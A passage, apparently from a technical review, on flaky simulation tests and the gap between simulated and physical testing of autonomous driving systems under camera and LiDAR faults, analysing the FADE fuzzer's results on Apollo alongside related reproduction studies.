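| BeamNG, built-in driver alone on a single-lane road (lane-keeping only) | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so flakiness depends heavily on the scenario. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot was steadier than Transfuser because its conventional controller corrects small errors from its neural networks. Apollo is modular like Pylot, which is mildly encouraging for FADE, but none of these studies tested Apollo.

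Discarding runs with physically impossible events would not solve the problem. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests and found only one with such an event, in which the streets disappeared. In the other tests, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as the car hitting another vehicle in some runs and missing it in others.

### A harmless fault that gets the blame

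Take again a harmless fault that FADE tries in 40 instances per scenario, and suppose that any run has a 10% chance of a violation with or without it. These numbers are assumed, not measured. On average, four of the 40 faulty runs will contain a violation. FADE blames the fault if more than five do, and the chance of that is

P(more than 5 of 40) = 1 − Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.21,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 5 and C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 40. The harmless fault therefore gets the blame in about 21% of the scenarios that FADE tests. With 100 scenarios, about ten would drop out because the fault-free run happened to contain a violation, and about 19 of the remaining 90 would count against the fault. That is nearly twice as many as FADE recorded for raindrops.

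The result also depends on how the chance of a violation is distributed across scenarios. If 20 scenarios had a 50% chance of a violation and the other 80 had none, the average would still be 10%. The fault-free run would be safe in about ten of the 20, and violations in nearly all of those ten would then be attributed to the fault.

### How a search collects lucky scores

A search that keeps the best score it has seen will tend to keep scores that were good by chance. Suppose that, across runs with the same harmless fault, the smallest time to collision averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The lowest of 40 such values will be about 1.9 seconds. If the fault-free run scored 3 seconds, the instance with the lowest value appears to shorten the time to collision by 1.1 seconds, and the search will produce variations of it that are no more dangerous than any other instance.

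If FADE keeps a survivor's original score without rerunning the survivor, a lucky score can also displace a better candidate. An instance that actually reduces the time to collision to 2.2 seconds would rank below the lucky one on added risk. Four lucky survivors could end the search early, because new instances would seldom beat them. Rerunning the four survivors in each generation and averaging their scores would weaken both effects, but each generation would then need eight drives instead of four.

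Amini and colleagues measured how much variation between runs of the same test affects a random search. One version of the search ran each test once, and another ran each test ten times and kept the worst score. The second version found significantly more extreme scores on every requirement they compared. The number of lane-keeping failures in BeamNG rose from 240 to 669 per 1,000 tests, and the number of times Pylot came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 to 66.

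Their largest increase is doubtful. They report that reruns raised the number of times CARLA's built-in driver came too close to fixed objects from 122 to 888. A rerun can add a failure only where the verdict changes between runs, and they had counted 163 such tests out of 1,000 for that requirement, too few to account for 766 more failures. The figures for Pylot and BeamNG don't have this problem.

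Keeping the worst of ten runs is reasonable for finding out whether the car can ever crash in a scenario. Comparing that worst run with a single run of a healthy car is unfair, because the healthy car had only one chance to fail. FADE's comparison is unbalanced in the same way.

### Evidence from FADE's mildest faults

Chance violations were probably rare in Tian and colleagues' set-up. Five of FADE's camera faults, including mist, caused violations in fewer than one scenario out of 100 on average, and they went through the same search and counting rule as the others. If chance alone could produce 19 violations out of 100, it should have done so for mist as well. The totals of 20 or 30 for the worst camera faults are therefore hard to explain by chance.

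How rare chance violations must be to keep the total low depends on how many instances FADE tried, which varies between searches. With 40 instances, a 4% chance of a violation per run would produce a total of about 0.5. With 12 instances, the fewest a search can use if each generation adds four, even a 13% chance would produce only about 0.2, because six violations in 12 runs are unlikely. A low total therefore rules out frequent chance violations only if the search was fairly long.

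LiDAR also has no harmless control equivalent to mist, because even the mildest of the eight LiDAR faults caused violations in 51 scenarios. The mist results show that altering camera images does not by itself disrupt the software, but altering a point cloud takes a different amount of computing time and could delay different messages. The LiDAR totals of 51 to 95 are too high to be chance at the rates the camera results suggest, but they don't rule out a delay caused by the injection routine itself. A LiDAR fault with a strength of zero would provide the missing control.

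The mild faults show only that the totals are sound, not whether a particular crash with a broken lens would happen again. A dangerous fault can still have unpredictable results if it leaves the car so little room that a few centimetres determine whether it crashes. A developer debugging such a crash may rerun the test and see nothing wrong.

### Comparing rates instead of single results

The obvious remedy is to run each scenario several times with the fault and several times without it, then compare how often each version fails. Suppose the car fails in 2 of 20 runs without the fault and 12 of 20 with it. If the fault made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 450 such experiments. A tester could conclude that the fault raises the risk of failure, even though neither version gives the same result every time.

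Small effects take far more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 runs with the fault and 200 without it. At half a minute per run, that is more than three hours for one fault instance in one scenario.

Testers can save time by pooling scenarios. They could run each of 100 scenarios once with a preselected fault instance and once without, then consider only the scenarios where the two results differ. If 12 fail only with the fault and 10 fail only without it, there is little reason to blame the fault. A split of 30 to 3 would be very unlikely by chance. FADE can't currently make this comparison because it skips every scenario in which the fault-free run is unsafe. Testers should also do both runs of a pair close together in time on the same computer, so that a busy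 processor affects both.

Instances that a search has selected need fresh runs, since their original scores are partly luck. FADE found an average of about 835 scenarios with violations across the 24 faults each time Tian and colleagues ran the experiment. Rerunning one violating instance from each scenario ten times with the fault and ten times without it would take 16,700 drives, or nearly six days on one computer. The search itself takes at least ten days at the same speed, so the extra time seems reasonable for learning which failures recur.

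Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a quicker check before the main experiment, which is to run at least 30 scenarios at least ten times each. That takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes, or two and a half hours if it lasts half a minute. Tian and colleagues published no such check for Apollo in SORA-SVL, so we have to infer the rate of chance violations from mist.

Many testers have discarded flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, discarded its flaky tests, which made up between 1% and 5% of the total, depending on the definition of failure. This keeps the data clean but also removes scenarios in which the car is close to an accident. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running the tests in two simulators instead and placing more trust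 in results on which they agree. For FADE, this would mean connecting Apollo and all the fault models to a second simulator, and a borderline scenario could still give different results in each.

### Predicting which tests are flaky

Testers can do fewer reruns if they know which tests need them. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky, meaning that its scores would vary noticeably between runs. The classifiers use the test's settings, such as vehicle positions and weather, along with the scores from that run. For Pylot, the best classifier found 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged were flaky.

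They then used the predictions to decide when to rerun a test. For 1,000 Pylot tests, this took 3,631 simulations instead of the 10,000 needed to run every test ten times. A simple rule that ran every test twice and continued as long as the scores differed needed 7,391. In BeamNG, where most tests were flaky, the simple rule needed slightly fewer simulations than the classifier, 4,153 against 4,396. Neither method found scores quite as extreme as the full set of reruns did.

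These savings don't account for the simulations needed to train the classifier. Its training data came from 1,000 tests run ten times each, which takes 39 days of simulation at 5.6 minutes per Pylot run. The classifier saves about 6,400 simulations per 1,000 tests, so it must be used on about 1,600 new tests to save as many simulations as its training data required.

A fault fuzzer runs many more tests than that, so prediction could be worthwhile. But the classifier would have to be trained on runs with faults as well as healthy ones, because a scenario that is steady with a clean lens may become flaky with a muddy one. The tester would also need to rerun some of the tests that the classifier labels steady, because it misses a quarter of the flaky ones.

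### Shortening a failing test

After finding a failure, a tester needs to work out which part of the drive caused it. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test and checks whether the rest still fails. The standard method runs each shortened test once, which doesn't work if the test is flaky. A shortened drive may end safely because the tester removed the cause of the crash, or only by chance.

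Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method as follows:

1. Run the original test 30 times, group similar failures together, and choose the most common group as the target.
2. Cut off everything after the failure, then remove the first half of what remains.
3. Run the shortened test 30 times. Accept it if the target failure is not much rarer than before and its measurements, such as where it happened, show no significant difference.
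4. If the shortened test passes this check, cut it again. If not, put back part of what was removed.

A failure counts as "not much rarer" in the shortened test if its odds in the original are at most 1.68 times its odds in the shortened one. For example, if the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened test must fail in at least 12 of 30.

Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so a faster version continues after one run if the failure looks typical of the target group. It does the full 30-run check when a candidate does not reproduce the failure and again before accepting the final result. If the check fails, it goes back to an earlier candidate.

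Valle and colleagues tried their methods on software that assigns lifts to passengers, a small rover that follows a track, and a robot arm. The rover is the most like a car. The table shows how long a variant of the faster method took on three simulated tracks, and how often the final shortened test reproduced the failure. Each entry is an average of five attempts.

| Runs per full check | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
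|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 hours, 86% | 2.0 hours, 56% | 2.1 hours, 84% |
| 20 | 3.8 hours, 99% | 4.2 hours, 79% | 3.4 hours, 81% |
| 30 | 6.8 hours, 96% | 3.3 hours, 100% | 5.8 hours, 93% |
| 40 | 14.8 hours, 86% | 12.1 hours, 96% | 7.5 hours, 98% |

Ten runs were clearly too few on track 2. Increasing the number of runs from 30 to 40 added a lot of time with no consistent benefit. Each entry is based on only five attempts, so smaller differences mean little.

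Valle and colleagues also found that shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones. This makes sense because a shorter drive gives small differences less time to grow. It is also partly a result of the acceptance rule, which rejects tests that fail much less often but not tests that fail more often. They acknowledge that if a shortened test fails only a few times, the comparison of measurements has too little data to detect a difference, so a different kind of failure could be accepted.

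To use this method, FADE would also need to test each shortened scenario without the fault, because starting the drive later might put the car at full speed 10 metres behind a stationary vehicle, where it would crash either way. The tester should reject a shortened scenario if the healthy car starts to fail as well. Each check would need 30 runs with the fault and 30 without, which would take half an hour at half a minute per drive. Narrowing a 60-second drive down to the right second by repeated halving takes about six checks, or three hours for each failure.

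## Repeating simulated failures on physical vehicles

A failure that recurs in 30 out of 30 simulated runs could still be caused by the simulator, for example if the camera network recognises rendered pedestrians less reliably than real ones. To find out, testers have to repeat the test with a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a simulated failure that doesn't happen on the road a false alarm. The simulator can also show a safe drive where the real car would fail, which creates false confidence. Tian and colleagues repeated only simulated failures, which is enough to count false alarms. To count missed failures, testers also have to repeat simulated passes.

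### Paper, confetti and a flashlight

Their vehicle was a small electric chassis running Apollo 6.0 EDU, with one high-definition camera and a LiDAR with 32 laser lines. They tested five fault conditions, which cover six of FADE's 24 fault models because the high beam combines two:

- For lens occlusion, they covered the same part of the lens with paper as in the simulated failure.
- For mud spots, they scattered coloured confetti on the lens at set densities and positions.
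- For LiDAR deflection, they turned the sensor by hand to the simulated angle.
- For LiDAR displacement, they moved the sensor's mounting and fastened it in the new position.
- For the high beam, they shone a powerful flashlight at the camera and LiDAR from a set angle above the front of the vehicle.

For each condition, they randomly picked one violation from each of the ten simulation runs, ensuring that the ten had different fault settings and scenarios. They then checked five times whether each violation also occurred on the vehicle, for a total of 50 tests per condition and 250 overall.

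| Condition | Lowest round | Average | Highest round | Failures in 50 tests | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 50% | 60% | 70% | 30 | 46–72% |
| Mud spots | 50% | 62% | 70% | 31 | 48–74% |
| LiDAR deflection | 70% | 82% | 90% | 41 | 69–90% |
| LiDAR displacement | 70% | 80% | 90% | 40 | 67–89% |
| High beam on both sensors | 80% | 92% | 100% | 46 | 81–97% |

The counts follow from the published averages. The intervals assume that the 50 tests were independent, so they would be wider if some rounds reused the same cases. The percentages are reproduction rates, the share of selected simulated failures that happened again on the vehicle. Tian and colleagues call them the "AV failure rate", which could be misread as the share of all drives that fail.

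Physical faults have an advantage over simulated ones because errors in the fault model's formula can't affect them. The printed formula for a tilted LiDAR misplaces objects at the sides, so it is somewhat reassuring that most of the selected failures recurred with a physically tilted LiDAR.

The other substitutes are less convincing. Confetti is dry and has sharp edges, while mud smears. A LiDAR usually filters out light outside the narrow infrared band of its laser, and many flashlights emit little in that band, so the flashlight may have affected mainly the camera. Tian and colleagues don't report how the flashlight affected the point cloud or how accurately they could set the LiDAR's angle by hand. An error of 0.3 degrees would shift the measured position of a vehicle 40 metres ahead by 21 centimetres.

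### What a reproduction rate measures

The largest gap in the experiment is that Tian and colleagues report no fault-free runs on the physical vehicle, although their method depends on such runs in simulation. If the vehicle would have failed 15 of the 50 lens occlusion tests even with clean, level sensors, the paper covering the lens might have caused only 15 of the 30 failures.

The choice of obstacles makes this a practical concern. To protect people and vehicles, Tian and colleagues used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Apollo's camera network might not recognise a box, which has no legs, wheels or brake lights, even through a clean lens. Most of the simulated violations with serious camera faults occurred when a nearby road user changed speed or direction, and the paper doesn't explain how the boxes imitated that. It also doesn't describe the test road, the speeds, or how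 the researchers recreated a simulated highway or intersection there.

The meaning of "reproduced" is also unclear. FADE has four safety rules, and Tian and colleagues don't say whether the physical vehicle had to break the same one as the simulated vehicle. If the simulated car hit a pedestrian but the physical car stopped too early and never reached its destination, the failure would count as reproduced only if breaking any of the rules was enough.

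Each selected case seems to have been run only once on a physical vehicle, so a 60% failure rate has two possible explanations. Perhaps 60% of the cases always fail on the road and the rest never do, which would mean the simulator was wrong about 40% of them. Or perhaps every case fails in 60% of runs, which would mean the simulator was right that all of them are dangerous. Running each case several times would distinguish between the two. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports running two scenarios 15 times each with a full-size car on a closed road. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 11 of 15 runs and failed to steer clear of a scooter in 9 of 15, so a single run of either scenario could easily have ended safely.

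Some of the failures that didn't recur on the road might not have recurred in the simulator either, because a search tends to select violations that happened partly by chance. If a typical selected violation recurred in only 70% of simulated reruns, a physical rate of 60% would mean that the simulator and road results agreed quite well. Tian and colleagues didn't publish such reruns. They also didn't report repeating any single case on the road, so their conclusion that sensor faults have "reliable and deterministic" effects there goes well beyond the data.

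Lens occlusion and mud spots together led to failures in 61 of 100 physical tests, and the two LiDAR faults in 81 of 100. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the simulator is more accurate for LiDAR. In simulation, a tilted LiDAR led to violations in 95 of 100 scenarios and lens occlusion in only about 26, so a small mismatch between the simulated and physical set-ups is more likely to turn a lens occlusion failure into a safe drive.

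A reproduction rate should therefore be reported with the share of simulated passes that fail on the road. If the vehicle with a tilted LiDAR failed on the road in 82% of simulated failures and also in 80% of simulated passes, the simulator would be almost useless for telling dangerous tilts from harmless ones, but it would be very good at this if the vehicle failed in only 5% of the passes. FADE's physical tests are compatible with both possibilities.

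The share of simulated passes that would fail on the road also determines how many real failures the simulator misses. Suppose a fuzzer simulates 1,000 fault instances, of which 100 fail, and 80 of those failures recur on the road. The reproduction rate is 80% regardless of how many of the 900 passes would fail there. If 5% of them would, the simulator has found 80 of 125 real failures. If 20% would, it has found 80 of 260.

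Tian and colleagues physically tested only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, which left out mild faults such as mist, dust and a tilted camera. They cite the cost of sensors and the safety of people and vehicles. These are good reasons not to crack a lens or send a pedestrian in front of a test car, but weaker reasons to omit mild faults and fault-free drives, since misting a lens costs nothing and driving without a fault is safer than driving with a tilted LiDAR.

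### Seven cases on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a test track, including tests the car had passed in simulation as well as ones it had failed. Their study involved no sensor faults. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

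The researchers first built a detailed copy of the track in the LGSVL simulator from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. Because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, a pedestrian at that limit has little room in front of the car but more than a metre at its side. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. To repeat on the track, the researchers chose two unsafe tests (F1 and F2), three safe tests with settings close to those of unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two safe tests with settings close to those of other safe ones (S1 and S2). On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy that looks similar to a real person to cameras and LiDAR.

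| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.2 m | 2.1, 2.2, 4.0, 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.9 m | 2.4, 3.2, 1.6, 2.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.1 m | 7.2, 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.8 m | 3.4, 8.0, 14.4, 8.1, 8.5 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.9 m | 1.9, 6.4, 5.7 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.5 m | 2.8, 8.5, 7.9 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 6.0 m | 6.4, 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

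Five of the eight runs of failing tests were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The rough 95% interval for that rate is 31% to 86%, so the true rate could be lower or higher than any of FADE's rates. Fourteen of the 15 runs of the other tests were safe, with an interval of 70% to 99%.

If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats all 23 runs as independent, and they came from only seven tests. Both tests that failed in simulation produced at least one unsafe run on the track, as did one of the other five, and this would happen by chance one time in seven. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

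A rate of 14 safe runs in 15 could still leave many dangerous tests among the simulated passes, because about 1,268 tests passed in simulation and only about 26 failed. If one in 15 of the passes were unsafe on the track, they would include about 85 dangerous tests, compared with about 16 among the simulated failures. The true number of dangerous passes is probably lower, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose three passes that were close to failures. All five runs of the two clearly safe tests were safe, but five runs are too few to rule out even a fairly high failure rate.

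Results varied widely between repeats of the same test. In M2, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. In S1, one run came within 30 centimetres of counting as unsafe, while the other two had more than five metres to spare. If the researchers had run each test only once, they could have judged M3 either a near miss or harmless. The car stayed further from the dummy than in simulation in 17 of the 23 runs, so the simulator was not consistently too optimistic.

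Some of this variation came from the equipment. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at a set distance or time, so an operator started a countdown when the car began to move and triggered the platform by hand. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so a half-second timing error would put it half a metre out of place. Five of the 23 runs finished within half a metre of the safety limit.

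To see how much of the difference came from such mistakes, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths by the average gap between two paths after lining up their timing, and by the worst deviation in metres or seconds.

| Paths compared | Average gap | Worst deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Track and simulation | 0.9–1.4 | 5.1–10.9 |
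| Repeated simulations | 0.2–0.4 | 1.1–3.7 |

The repeated simulations differed from each other, but much less than they differed from the track results. Variation between simulation runs therefore explains only part of the mismatch. It also provides some direct evidence that Apollo's driving varies between runs. Fremont and colleagues regard LGSVL itself as deterministic, so they attribute the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

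They also replayed the recordings to look for the cause of each unsafe run. In the F1 run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the other unsafe F1 run, it detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and going first. The same planning problem occurred in two runs of F2, while in a third Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A simulated failure can thus recur on the track for a different reason, and a tester who checks only whether the car failed would count it as reproduced. For FADE, testers would have to check in the recordings whether the tilted sensor caused the physical failure in the same way as the simulated one.

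Setting up the track took about eight people half a day. Around 25 runs, at 10 to 15 minutes each, then took another half day. At that pace, FADE's 250 physical tests would have taken about 42 to 63 hours, compared with about two hours in a simulator at half a minute per drive.

### What the simulated passes hid on a scaled car

Small vehicles make larger experiments affordable. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a one-sixteenth scale car on an 11-metre indoor track, at up to 5 km/h, and a simulated copy of both. It tested three neural networks that steered using camera images, which the researchers corrupted in 19 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. They ran each of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength once in simulation and once on the physical car.

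Unlike Tian and colleagues, they first tested how the physical car drove with clean images. Each network completed 50 laps without leaving the track, so if a car left it on a single lap with corrupted images, the corruption was very probably the cause.

They scored each run by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early it happened. The score was the same in simulation and reality for 58% of the combinations. The physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. By contrast, of 36 combinations involving deliberate attacks on the images, 16 did less harm on the physical car and none did more. A simulator can therefore be either too lenient or too harsh.

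Of 86 simulated passes, 25 (29%, with a rough interval of 21% to 39%) failed on the physical car. Judging from the paper's tables, which don't add up exactly, about nine in ten simulated failures also ended in some kind of failure on the physical car. If Stocco and colleagues had repeated only the simulated failures, as Tian and colleagues did, they would have reported a reproduction rate of about 90% and missed the 25 failures that occurred only on the physical car.

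These figures don't transfer to Apollo. The cars only had to stay in their lane, with no LiDAR and no other traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution that small-scale physical tests alone don't establish what a full-size vehicle would do. The study used separate networks for the two settings, one trained on simulated images and the other on real ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

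Stocco and colleagues then looked for a way to avoid repeating every pass. During each simulated drive, they had the network compute its steering angle many times with random parts of it switched off. If the answers varied a lot, the network was uncertain. They proposed to repeat only the passes in which uncertainty was above the median:

| Simulated passes | Number | Failed on the physical car |
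|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Low uncertainty | 44 | 4 (9%) |

A tester could skip 44 of the 86 physical tests and still find 21 of the 25 failures, missing 16% of them. The paper reports 5% of failures missed, but it divides the four missed failures by all 86 tests. At the stated five minutes per test, skipping 44 tests would save less than four hours, whereas the paper reports a saving of about 13.

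For a system like Apollo, which has many networks and a conventional planner, a tester could try a simpler method, such as ranking the simulated passes by how close the car came to another road user. Nobody has shown that this would work for sensor faults.

### Artificial and real raindrops on a full-size car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested two driving systems on a full-size vehicle, a Volkswagen Passat. One is a neural network that steers using camera images, and the other is a small modular system based on Autoware that relies on LiDAR. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings.

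The researchers used 72 artificial disturbances, 41 for the camera and 31 for the LiDAR. A program corrupted the sensor data while a real car drove on a real street. This approach makes it easy to repeat a fault exactly without touching the sensor. Its main limitation is speed, because the program had 33 milliseconds to process each camera image and 200 for each point cloud. Two of the snow models needed more than 20 seconds per point cloud, so the researchers wrote simpler versions for use on the road.

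For each disturbance, the researchers started with the strongest setting and reduced it until the car completed the route. This gives a rough threshold for failure, but they tested each setting only once, so one chance success could end the search too early. The tests on the moving car took 119 runs.

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared these runs with the effect of the same disturbances on recorded sensor data. Unlike the simulator in FADE's comparison, a recording doesn't respond to the car's decisions. For the camera system, steering error on recorded images correlated moderately with failure on the road (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the five worst disturbances in the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40.

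The recordings could be misleading. Under one kind of LiDAR noise, the software still detected 96% of the objects in them that it had detected in clean data, yet the car failed at all three noise strengths. During the drives, the researchers noticed that the software briefly stopped detecting parked cars and then detected them again, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. A misaligned point cloud, the disturbance most like FADE's tilted and displaced LiDAR, also led to failure at all three strengths. This supports Tian and colleagues' finding that misalignment is dangerous, though this system had no camera to compensate for the LiDAR.

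The most useful part of the study for judging fault models is a smaller experiment with real disturbances. The researchers compared the camera system with a version they had trained further on artificially corrupted images, alternating between the two. Each version drove the full route three times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Completed runs, original network | Completed runs, retrained network |
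|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The normal runs provide a fault-free physical baseline, which FADE's tests lack. The original network completed all three normal runs but only one of the 12 runs with a disturbance, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence for any single condition is weaker. With three normal and three muddy runs, for example, three failures would all occur in the muddy runs by chance one time in 20.

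A system that passes a test with simulated raindrops may still fail with real ones. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the strongest setting, but with real raindrops it failed every time, after 35% to 61% of the route. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the real raindrops were tested on a longer route and on different days, and the artificial ones had only one run at that setting. But the results suggest that an artificial fault can be too mild even when everything else about the test is real. FADE's raindrops caused violations in only about 10 of 100 scenarios, and Tian and colleagues didn't try real ones.

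The retrained network's results suggest that a fault model can be useful without being accurate. The artificial images only loosely resembled real mud or glare, but after the network was retrained on them, all 12 runs in the disturbed conditions succeeded. A fault model that helps improve the software may still predict the car's failure rate poorly.

### A better use of 250 drives

Tian and colleagues' 250 physical tests were a large experiment for this field. The same number of drives could measure both false alarms and missed failures. For each scenario, a tester could choose two instances of the same fault, one that caused a failure in simulation and a milder one that did not. The vehicle would drive the scenario three times with each instance and three times without a fault. Both instances can share the fault-free runs, so each scenario takes nine drives. Testing 27 scenarios would take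 243 drives and cover about five scenarios for each of FADE's five conditions.

The results for a scenario could be read as follows, where "fails" means that the vehicle failed in most of the three runs:

| Instance that failed in simulation | Instance that passed in simulation | No fault | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Safe | Safe | The simulator was right about both instances |
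| Safe | Safe | Safe | The simulated failure was a false alarm |
| Fails | Fails | Safe | The simulator missed a dangerous instance |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The scenario or the test equipment is to blame |

Three runs are too few to draw a conclusion about any one scenario, so the tester would draw conclusions from all 27 together. The reproduction rate would also be less precise than with 250 separate failures. If 22 of the 27 simulated failures recurred, the interval would be roughly 63% to 92%. That loss of precision seems acceptable, because a more precise rate doesn't help if the vehicle might have failed without the fault.

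The tester should vary the order of the nine drives so that fading light or a draining battery doesn't always coincide with the same condition. Faults that take long to set up, such as a moved LiDAR, may need to stay in place for several drives in a row. In that case the tester could do some of the fault-free runs before the fault and some after it, which would also show whether the sensor had returned to its original position.

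Simulated passes that came close to failure are the most likely to fail on the road, so repeating them is a good way to find new dangers. But a tester who repeated only those would overestimate how often passes fail there. In Stocco and colleagues' data, half of the uncertain passes failed, compared with 29% of all passes. The tester can correct for this by also repeating some comfortable passes and weighting the two groups by their share of the simulated tests. The sample should also include faults that hardly ever caused violations in simulation, such as mist and dust on the camera.

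The tester also needs to record what happened in each drive. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a small car through matching simulated and physical scenes and measured the positions of the car and obstacles 100 times a second with a motion-capture system. On a full-size track, precise satellite positioning could provide much of the same data. The tester could then put the measured positions, timings and sensor angle back into the simulator and run each drive several times, as Fremont and colleagues did. If the simulated car then behaves like the physical one, the original mismatch came from an inaccurate scene setup. If it still behaves differently in every rerun, the simulator or the fault model is the more likely cause.

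Before the first drive, the tester should write down what counts as a reproduced failure, such as breaking the same rule at about the same place. The tester should also record the vehicle's smallest distance to another road user, because a covered lens can be dangerous even if the vehicle hits nothing.

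## Why simulator and road disagree, and tests that combine them

A simulator can produce two kinds of error, false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm takes up engineers' time, and changing the software to fix it can make the car worse. For example, if a camera network recognises real pedestrians but misses rendered ones, developers might lower its detection threshold until the real car brakes for litter bins. False confidence is more dangerous because nobody investigates a test that passes in simulation.

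The same inaccuracy can make a simulator miss a real collision in one scenario and report a false one in another. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the simulated car may stop short of a pedestrian whom the real car would hit. In another scenario, it may stop so abruptly that the vehicle behind hits it, when the real car's gentler braking would have avoided the collision. A tester therefore can't make every test result more conservative just by weakening the simulated brakes.

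### Six places where the two can differ

In an October 2026 mapping of 235 studies on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. The examples in this table are invented, except for Apollo's limit on the distance between lanes.

| Part of the test | Possible difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The simulated map puts two lanes 8 centimetres too close together | Apollo changes lanes in simulation but refuses to on the road |
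| Other road users | A simulated driver brakes after 0.5 seconds, a human after 1.5 | At 15 metres per second, the human travels 15 metres further before braking |
| Sensing | The simulated LiDAR gets a strong return from a black car | The software detects the car earlier than it would on the road |
| Localisation | The simulator supplies the exact position, but the real estimate is 40 centimetres off | A car with 75 centimetres to spare on each side has 35 on one of them |
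| Vehicle dynamics | The real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later | At 20 metres per second, the car needs 4 more metres to stop |
| Computing hardware | The car's own computer takes 0.1 seconds longer | At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres further before it reacts |

Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. The mapping lists 109 studies on the realism of scenes and road users, 105 on perception and 37 on vehicle dynamics. Only seven looked at localisation, none as the main subject. Two modelled the computer's timing, and six connected a real controller.

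Errors in different parts of the simulator can also cancel out. If the simulated camera detects a pedestrian 5 metres too late and the simulated brakes stop the car 5 metres too soon, the simulated car stops where the real one would. If a tester then covers the lens, so that the LiDAR has to detect the pedestrian, only the braking error remains, and the simulated car stops 5 metres sooner than the real one would.

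### Few studies measure the gap in several ways

An unrealistic image matters to a tester only if it changes the car's driving enough to change the test result. A slight blur may make no difference, while a small delay can determine whether a car that brakes at the last moment hits something. To trace such effects, researchers have to measure more than one step, such as the image, the driving and the test result.

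Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four families. They found 107 studies that compared sensor data or perception, 96 driving behaviour, 37 vehicle dynamics, and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. These totals imply that 140 studies used a single family and 34 used none.

Even a study that uses all four may not show how they are related. For example, measuring image quality and counting collisions doesn't show that better images would prevent collisions. To show that, a researcher would have to change only the images and see whether the test verdict changed.

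Only 50 of the 235 studies compared simulation with physical experiments that had a real scene, real sensing and real vehicle control. Recorded pictures are enough to check a simulated camera, but not how the car drives.

### Faults add another model

A simulator that reproduces a fault-free car perfectly can still reproduce a faulty one inaccurately, because the fault is modeled separately and that model may be wrong. For example, when mud covers part of a real lens, a camera with automatic exposure may brighten the rest of the picture until the sky turns white. A routine that paints mud onto the finished image misses this effect because it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

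A tester can separate errors in the fault model from errors in the simulator by running three versions of a test: real mud on a real car, artificial mud added to a real car's images, and the same artificial mud in the simulator. If the car behaves differently in the first two, the fault model is inaccurate, and if it behaves differently in the last two, the simulator is inaccurate.

The physical tests of FADE changed the driving environment and the faults at the same time, so the simulator, the fault model or chance could explain why some failures didn't recur. The tests with real and artificial raindrops on a full-size car came closer to isolating the effect of the fault model.

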